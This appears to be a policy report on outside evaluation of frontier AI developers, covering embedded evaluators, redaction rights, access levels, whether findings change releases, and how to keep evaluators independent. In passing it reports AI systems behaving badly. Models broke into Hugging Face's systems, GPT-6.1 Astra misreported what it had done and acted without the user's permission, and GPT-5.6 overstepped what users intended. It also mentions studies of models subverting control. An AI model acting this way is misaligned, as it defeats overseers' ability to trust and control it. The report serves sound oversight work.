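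Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Some dangers also depend on how a company works, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model that staff are using.

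Employees learn many things they did not know to ask about. Someone at Heron's developer who wonders how well the filter works can ask a colleague or search the company's chat, and may come across the three successful attacks. An outsider who has to request each document would need to suspect that the attacks had happened before asking about them.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that were more limited than the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. Anthropic kept the original phrase, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture,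 and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### What the agreements allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval. The contracts treated both their results on unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester might therefore also have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

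Evaluators can say much more about their limits under the 2026 agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its terms in detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project at OpenAI. The table compares both pilots with METR's study at Anthropic. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
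|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Developer's approval of staff | – | – | Required |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
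| Redaction rights | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | – | OpenAI's general protocol for the pilot | First OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |
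| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | What access it requested and received, and how this affected its conclusions |

Each of these evaluators can acknowledge limits on what it saw and what it published. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. But each company still decides which confidential evidence to make public.

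### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team started work at Anthropic on 12 August, about a month before the September pledges, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment and used its free tokens mostly for data analysis.

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss and describing other important redactions in the text. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe at all without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

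Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason in a study of what speeds up AI research. If METR's best evidence was a new training method, for example, publishing it would have let competitors copy the method and speed up too. But the same reason would apply to nearly any valuable trade secret, so readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have been dangerous to publish and how much would only have lost Anthropic its lead.

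Anthropic allowed some unwelcome findings to be published, including METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by July. The public probably learned that the private risk report was less confident than the public one only because an outsider had read both. Brinsa says the public was given the conclusion but not the evidence.

The evidence Anthropic redacted matters more because experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on a hard scientific question, rather than just trusting it to report a clear measurement accurately.

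A company can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and the public saw only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. A rule requiring companies to disclose every redaction would not have revealed these details, because Anthropic never included them in the report.

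### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outsiders to work inside the company, each on its own task. Apollo Research is sending six people. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

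A narrow task lets a small team examine one area thoroughly, but the team may miss problems outside it. Suppose Heron's developer invites an evaluator to study its virology tests. She may find every flaw in the 100 questions and never learn that another department has switched off the monitor on its programming agents. Transluce can reduce this risk a little by asking for more access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

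OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible grounds for checking people who will see company secrets, but a company could probably also use them to keep out an unwelcome critic.

### Models that nobody outside may read about

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But they can publish results only on released models.

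This restriction could keep the worst findings secret the longest. If Transluce found that an internal model behaved like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems, it could not tell the public. It might be able to report the finding once OpenAI released the model, because the 2025 contracts treated a model as non-public only if it was still unreleased on the proposed publication date. But if OpenAI shelved the model because of the finding, Transluce might never be able to publish it.

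OpenAI has a reasonable argument for some secrecy about unreleased models. Test results could show competitors what a model will be able to do, and OpenAI may still fix any problem they reveal before customers use it. These reasons would justify delaying publication better than banning it indefinitely, because staff may use an internal model for months and it can do harm without ever being sold.

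Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company. It can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. But the committee is part of the organisation under review, so this does not give the public or a regulator an independent check.

### What an employee says over lunch

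Apollo Research may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was down for a weekend. Apollo Research could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the agreed access did not cover the records, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

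The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, since the engineer may have confused a planned test with a failure. It also gives the company some control over which true stories the public hears. A refusal is hard to interpret because OpenAI might decline to confirm a statement that is false, true but embarrassing, or impossible to check in time.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule may deter employees who want to raise a concern without their managers finding out.

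### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

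OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this sort of evaluation, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims.

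The critics are right about the promise of employee-like access, since Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI's claim that the pilot fulfills its commitments under the White House Accord is plausible, but the accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator and does not mention employee-like access.

It is less clear whether OpenAI should have offered full access at once. No law required it to admit anyone, and Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. A company that has never had outsiders in its offices may need a trial period to work out security. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details. If the assessors still can't speak freely to staff then, inexperience will be a much weaker explanation for the limits.

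### The dismissals

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they were worried the company was going back on its promise to embed evaluators, according to NPR. One of them, Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR had carried out one such investigation.

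OpenAI's accusation and the researchers' concern are compatible. A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away its secrets, even to well-meaning outsiders, and it could do so while also reducing outside access. If the accusation against Korbak concerned his work with the evaluators, judging it fairly would depend on what OpenAI had authorised him to tell them. That work involved sharing information, and during an urgent investigation it may have been unclear what he was allowed to share.

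Whoever was right, the case could make other employees more cautious. An employee who notices a gap in Heron's safeguards might see little benefit to herself in telling an evaluator, and she now knows she could lose her job if she misjudges what is confidential. Evaluators rely on such employees to tell them where to look, so a few dismissals could keep more information from them than a contract clause could.

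### When the companies removed little that mattered

METR had more success publishing evidence in its first study of several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's explanation, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose but "had no editorial control" over the public report.

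As written, the approval rule was at least as strict as Anthropic's right to redact. Under an approval rule, evidence that the company never considers stays secret, whereas under a redaction right the evaluator can publish it unless the company objects. Yet METR stated that no company had withheld additional information important to METR's conclusions, except where explicitly noted in the report. A reader could therefore see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

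The subject may explain much of the difference. Evidence about how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker, but it is less useful to a competitor than knowing how to do AI research faster. Companies may also have been more relaxed because the pilot covered four of them, so none would look unusually secretive or exposed. The outcome shows that the public can get more than a verdict even when a company has a veto over confidential evidence. It also shows that a contract that works well for one study could work badly for the next.

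### Three levels of access

So far, the evaluators have had to negotiate their access with each developer. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but it does not explain what this means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January:

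- *AL1* is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes together with its reasoning. This might be enough for a small update to an existing model.
- *AL2* is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
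- *AL3* is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the release depends on the evaluator's results.

The level of access can change a test's result. Suppose Heron gets a laboratory question wrong. An evaluator with black-box access who asks once records a failure, but with grey-box access she might see that Heron assigned the correct answer a probability of 45%. If Heron answered ten times, sampling from its own probabilities, it would be right at least once more than 99% of the time. A user who asks repeatedly might therefore get the information that the evaluator thought Heron lacked.

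Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had usually received days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest evaluations on their scale last more than 20 business days, which leaves time to design new tests and repeat those with surprising results. Longer evaluations also take more of the company's staff time and can delay a release.

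They believe that the three levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. A shared scale would help a regulator notice when a company had granted AL1 access for a model that needed AL3. But the embedded projects don't fit the scale neatly. METR had deep access to Anthropic's internal information but did not ask to use the unreleased models. Transluce will see internal records and raw reasoning over six weeks. That is generous in information and time, but it is largely unclear how far Transluce can look inside the models.

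The scale also does not cover publication. An evaluator could have complete access to Heron for a month under a contract that forbids it to tell anyone outside the company what it found. The evaluation might be excellent for a company that wants to improve its model, but officials deciding whether to allow the model would learn nothing from it.

### How much secrecy is reasonable

Companies have real reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could leak ways round a safety filter, or use the probabilities in a model's output to work out parts of its design. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Less than three weeks after METR finished its study at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that METR would be working there too.

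METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

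These risks justify controlling how evaluators handle information more than they justify withholding it. Other industries already let inspectors read documents in a secure room, give them accounts that expire, and record which files they open. Transluce will work on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's devices, so much of the material does not have to leave the building. But no security measure can protect a secret once an evaluator puts it in a public report, so the company has a stronger claim to a say in what is published.

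Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside AI companies will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. They can bring a different outlook to the published evidence, and they have less to gain than company staff from going faster. Publication also helps them tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company.

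Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Anthropic's concern about accelerating others does not apply to most of these details. If it published exactly how it monitors its AI agents, competitors could become safer without developing AI faster. The decision is harder when the same evidence would help with both. For example, a chart of how staff use AI agents reveals the risk but also shows competitors how to organise the work.

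Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. That is a useful standard for other reports, but METR's November study of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, could not meet it.

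### What a redaction notice can repair

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that Heron can automate virology research. The evidence she may publish is twice as likely if Heron cannot do this as if it can, and the evidence the company redacts is ten times as likely if it can as if it cannot. If the two are independent, she should conclude that the odds are five to one that Heron can. Readers would then see her warning alongside only the evidence against it.

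A redaction notice lets readers know that the warning depends on evidence they have not seen. Without it, they would probably conclude that the evaluator was careless, and the company could encourage them to think so. The notice also makes secrecy harder for the company, because journalists and legislators can ask why it removed the evidence that mattered most.

But readers still can't check the factor of ten. If the hidden evidence deserved a factor of only three, the odds would be 1.5 to one, and a sensible regulator might ask for more tests before restricting Heron. Readers also can't judge whether the redaction was necessary without seeing the missing text. And the evaluator can describe only what she saw, so no notice will mention a file that the company never showed her and that she never suspected existed.

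A second expert could check the first expert's reasoning and the redactions, but only if the developer shared the full report. The FRONTIER Act provides for an official review of redactions, so the company would no longer make the final decision about what counts as a secret. The public would still have to trust the official's judgment about whatever stayed hidden.

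## Whether outside findings change what is released

A company can let an evaluator see and publish everything and still release the model unchanged. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies act on outside findings and found little.

### 179 findings, 25 documented responses

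The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers kept 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

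For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no company response that met their criteria. A response had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the finding.

The researchers used developers' own frameworks to select the findings, so companies can't easily reply that they don't worry about these kinds of danger. This probably also leaves out some serious findings. For example, a report that Heron was good at mass manipulation might not have counted, because Heron's developer never listed that risk.

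The 86% covers all findings with no recorded public response, including any that companies acted on without saying so. If an outsider reported a way round Heron's filter and the developer repaired it the next day but mentioned only "improved reliability" in its release notes, the researchers would have to record no response. If companies had quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. Evaluators also report some flaws privately, and these may never appear in a published report. The 14% could also overstate outsiders' influence, because a company may credit an outsider for a repair it was going to make anyway.

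The study also counts repairs rather than releases, and a company can patch a filter without changing a launch date. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. That low count is harder to attribute to unreported action than the company figures are, because governments normally announce binding measures.

### A repair, a shutdown and a cancelled launch

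Some repairs prompted by outside testing are well documented. OpenAI has described how UK AISI tested its safeguards in 2025 and sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. The institute had also found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests, and OpenAI used them to measure and strengthen its monitoring.

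The institute could not have demanded any of this. OpenAI had reason to cooperate because it wanted safeguards that worked, and nobody was asking it to give up a product. A company has much less reason to cooperate when the finding is that its model should not be sold.

The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic was one such case. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the order stemmed from a jailbreak that let users scan software for vulnerabilities with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone to be sure of complying. The company argued that the flaw was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

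Outsiders could not judge who was right. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. If that account is right, officials restricted Anthropic's models partly because they disliked its response, although no rule defined an adequate one.

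Companies have also held models back on their own initiative. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as the company put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the concerns came from internal testing. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Two months later Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks to develop better protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

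These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety before a launch, but they are less useful for predicting when. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that this model, too, was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, but released it anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or the Hugging Face break-in may have made the company more careful. OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for this kind of fault, so outsiders could not have foreseen either decision from the published rules.

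### Reporting, requiring an answer and stopping

Outside evaluators can usually report a problem, subject to the developer's redactions. An exit clause restricts them further by letting the developer block publication altogether, so the public may learn only that a review took place, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. A developer can also decline to supply the model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two refusals by Anthropic to UK AISI within a month.

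Under the voluntary arrangements, no outsider can require a developer to make a repair or give a written reason for not making one. The White House Accord leaves repairs to the company, under a committee of its own board. Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the developer has to determine whether a finding calls for more tests, a correction or limits on release. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but her description fits METR's experience in November, when Anthropic did not have to accept that it had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

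In the proper response that Kalkar and colleagues describe, the company would document what it had changed and why, and send this to the IVO and the public body that oversees it. The IVO would then test the system again, including for new faults caused by the correction. Suppose Heron's developer retrains its filter to block the three successful attacks, and an older attack starts working again. The developer would miss this if it checked only those three.

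A duty to answer would also remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer figures, because both quiet repairs and refusals would be documented. It would add little work for a careful company, which would still decide what to release.

The power to stop a release belongs to the developer's leadership. In the Frontier Model Forum's account of good practice, developers judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It isn't always clear who inside the company decides. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked "clear decision authority". Governments can stop some models by law, as the June order did, but no voluntary agreement gives an evaluator that power.

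### A stop outside the chief executive's control

In October, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposed that each leading developer admit an outside team that can do more than report. The idea comes from banking, where a supervisor can move from a question to a warning, then to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The bank knows these steps in advance, so it has a reason to take the early ones seriously. The paper argues that the companies that promised to embed evaluators have offered them a bank supervisor's access without the power to escalate in this way or to freeze or block anything.

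Under their proposal, a concern would go through three stages, each with a time limit:

1. The team takes it to a named senior person at the company.
2. If that does not settle it, the team takes it to the board.
3. If the board does not settle it either, the concern goes to an independent body outside the company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving one person the authority to stop any action on a short, published list. They suggest three such actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. This person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

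Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say how many days each stage should last. Suppose Heron's developer agrees to two days for the senior person, five for the board and three for the outside body. An evaluator who discovers on 1 March that the filter has failed will have a final decision by 11 March. That is too late for a launch on 4 March, so the contract would also need a brief emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. The company would have a right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and reason publicly.

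A contract would be enough to start with. Its stops would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind alone. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a stop to years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad. They think durable oversight will need a statute. A company could also negotiate a list that never applies, for instance by setting the capability level above anything it expects to build for years.

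The independent body is the least finished part of the plan. It makes the final decision on a disputed concern and on extending an emergency stop. But the outline at the end of the paper describes a panel of five to seven people who judge companies' statements about who holds control. The panel would not evaluate models and would have no power to stop anything. A panel like that could hardly decide in three days whether Heron's filter was good enough.

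The evidence for the plan is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from referees to stock-exchange trading halts, but say these illustrate principles and do not prove that the arrangement would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which their proposals would make more valuable. In one discouraging example they give, the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its stop orders.

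### False alarms and lost weeks

Anyone who can stop a release will sometimes do so by mistake. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models, ten of which are too dangerous to release. It stops eight of those ten and nine of the 90 safe ones. It judges 89 models correctly, but nine of its 17 stops are false alarms.

If each mistaken stop lasts two weeks, the developers lose 18 weeks in total and the public avoids eight dangerous releases. The delay is well worth it if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if the flaw is as minor as Anthropic said its own was in June. Stops therefore make sense only for a short list of grave dangers, with a rule on how much evidence a stop requires. An appeal can shorten a mistaken stop but not prevent it, and is of little use to a company that does not know what it has to disprove.

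Delay also harms people who would have used the model. A hospital's security staff might have used Heron to find a flaw in their network before a criminal did. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the autumn that a leading developer can survive a cancelled launch or a six-week delay, but they chose the timing themselves, and a smaller company might find either harder.

Under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a company could release its model if the evaluator ran out of time. Requiring the company to wait would let a slow evaluator block a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. An emergency stop that expires unless somebody extends it has the same weakness as OpenAI's proposal, because an understaffed body would let dangerous models be released by default. A government could set the default by capability, so that models near the capability limit wait for the evaluator and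 the rest are released on time.

### Evaluators without a public mandate

The company consents by contract to let the evaluator stop a release. But the people who might die in a catastrophe and the customers who would have to do without the model have not chosen the evaluator.

A published list of actions and thresholds helps because the evaluator then applies a limit someone else set. But the evaluator still has to use judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules only "relocate" discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. For example, whoever decides how to count Heron's 12 refusals still decides whether it passes.

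This is a strong reason not to let a private evaluator ban a model. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to answer, because the company still makes the decision, and a moderate objection to a ten-day pause. A public body could set the limit and the scoring rules, the evaluator could pause a release that appeared to exceed the limit, and an official answerable to an elected government could decide whether the pause should last. The official would have to give reasons, and the decision would be open to appeal. The people who shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a public mandate, but according to Anthropic they still did not tell the company exactly what was wrong.

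## What evaluator independence would require

An official deciding whether a paused model may go on sale has to rely on an evaluator's report, so the official needs to know how much the developer influenced it. An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. METR took no payment for its autumn study of Anthropic, but Anthropic had invited it in and could cut text from the report. At NASA, which faces a similar problem, the team that checks software on which astronauts' lives depend is technically independent of the team that builds it and has its own managers and budget, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

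Seven questions cover most of the ways a developer can influence an AI evaluation. An outsider can answer most of them by reading the contract or the law, without judging anyone's character. The answers in the table combine proposals from Kalkar and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, and Rosenbacke and colleagues with lessons from the Gujarat trial.

| Question | Minimum | Stronger form | Failure it prevents |
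|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer picks from a list that a public body has vetted, and cannot replace the evaluator because of its findings | A public body or a fund assigns the evaluator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator |
| Who pays? | No payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with the developer | A compulsory fund pays, with money guaranteed for several years | Softening a report to win the next contract |
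| Who sets the question and the test conditions? | The evaluator records its plan before testing and explains any later changes | A public body also sets the core questions and the scoring rules | A careful answer to a convenient question |
| Who grants access? | The developer provides what the plan requires, and the evaluator publishes any refusal | The law guarantees access | Mistaking missing evidence for good news |
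| Who edits the report? | The evaluator has the last word, and the developer may remove only listed kinds of secret, with a notice | Officials receive the full report and can overrule redactions | A warning that never reaches anyone who can act on it |
| Who settles disputes? | Somebody outside the developer's management decides by a fixed deadline | An outside arbitrator makes binding decisions | Winning by delay |
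| Who checks the evaluator? | The evaluator discloses its conflicts and methods, and an outsider reviews some of its work | A second team repeats a random sample, and a public body can suspend a bad evaluator | Careless or biased work that nobody notices |

Failing to meet one condition can make the others useless. Even if a fund chose and paid Heron's evaluator, a developer who could edit her report could remove any mention of the three successful attacks on the filter.

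### A fund that chooses and pays

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A law would oblige companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would run the fund. Each evaluation would go through four steps:

1. IVOs that want the job submit plans for it.
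2. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest rejects plans that fall short on methods, expertise or security. It compares prices only among the rest.
3. If several IVOs qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The developer may object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it may not choose a replacement.
4. The fund pays the IVO when it reaches agreed milestones, such as handing over its evidence, whatever the result.

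Requiring companies to help fund oversight has precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Public companies in the United States also have to pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million a year. Even at the lower figure, five companies would provide $50 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that should pay for an AAL-3 audit of each company.

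Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This is probably the most valuable feature of their plan, since auditors in Gujarat became much more honest under a system that included unannounced re-checks.

A fund would stop Egret's developer from choosing one of the three firms whose scoring lets the model pass, but the five firms would still score it differently. If the fund drew a firm at random, Egret would have a 60% chance of passing, and its release would depend on which firm was drawn. Somebody therefore also has to set one rule for how all evaluators count refused questions.

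The developers would also keep some influence as a group. No single company could cut off an evaluator that had offended it, but together they could lobby for a smaller fund. A voluntary fund would give evaluators even less independence. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust. Koivula and Tlaie would start their fund with contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, which could be arranged quickly, but any company could stop contributing.

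### Writing the plan before the test

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators record a plan before testing begins, specifying the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. They can change the plan later if they document the reason, and their report must separate the planned tests from further exploration.

For Heron, the plan would specify in advance whether a refusal counts as a correct answer, so nobody could choose a method after seeing the results. The evaluator could still follow up a chance remark about the filter, but readers would know that she had found the three attacks by exploring.

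The plan also needs a realistic timetable. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the reviewers work without a company deadline. They would also have each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number measures safety, and a company could manipulate both. But evaluators are falling behind if developers are always training the next model before anyone has resolved the findings on the last one.

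Sometimes the evidence will not support any conclusion. Suppose Heron's evaluator asks how many hours the hired testers spent attacking the filter, and the developer won't tell her. Kalkar and colleagues would let her report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result and state what was missing. They want to prevent companies from gaming an evaluation by withholding information.

This works only if the deployment rule doesn't treat "insufficient evidence" as a pass. If Heron could go on sale with that result, its developer would do better to hide how many hours the testers had than to admit they had only an afternoon. The rule could delay the release until the developer supplies the information, or allow only a limited release in the meantime.

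### An arbitrator for access

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to refuse an evaluator's request. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a company that objects must propose an alternative, such as letting the evaluator read a document in a secure room. If the two sides cannot agree, an outside arbitration authority makes a final, binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers request their data.

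The arbitrator would have to work fast. Transluce's assessment of OpenAI lasts six weeks, so a company that could dispute each request for two weeks could obstruct such an assessment almost as effectively as if it had a right to refuse. A panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work would hear disputes about the findings, and the fund would pay them. The record would show any disagreement that the panel could not resolve.

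Even an official auditor can struggle to examine a system without access to the people who built it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its decision software. The agency failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. They therefore want the law to require AI developers to share information with evaluators of products that other companies have built on the developers' models.

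### Who may edit, and who may read

METR published work on Anthropic under three sets of terms within three weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. For the study of 5 November, Anthropic had only the narrower right to redact. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

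Anthropic's right was broadest for the October review, but it redacted nothing, though it cut heavily in November. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The subject probably explains the difference, since the October review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

A company's veto over an evaluator's review can do harm, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed and doesn't learn of a veto unless the evaluator is allowed to disclose it. METR expects different terms in future.

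Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of publication, so that a developer's secrets would not force an evaluator to choose between telling everyone and telling no one:

- The company and the oversight body receive the full report. So does a regulator or court if the company has to correct something.
- Arbitrators and review panels receive the parts that concern their case.
- A business that uses the model learns how it performs in its own setting, without the developer's secrets.
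- Policymakers and standards bodies receive anonymous findings from many evaluations.
- The public receives a statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limitations.

Letting an official read the redacted evidence and ask another expert whether it supports METR's conclusions would fix the worst problem with METR's November study. But a public statement giving only the result and its limitations could easily become an excuse for publishing less. METR's report on Anthropic contained far more than that, even after the redactions. A law should make the public statement a minimum and let evaluators also publish any evidence that isn't secret.

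### The Forum's terms for working inside a company

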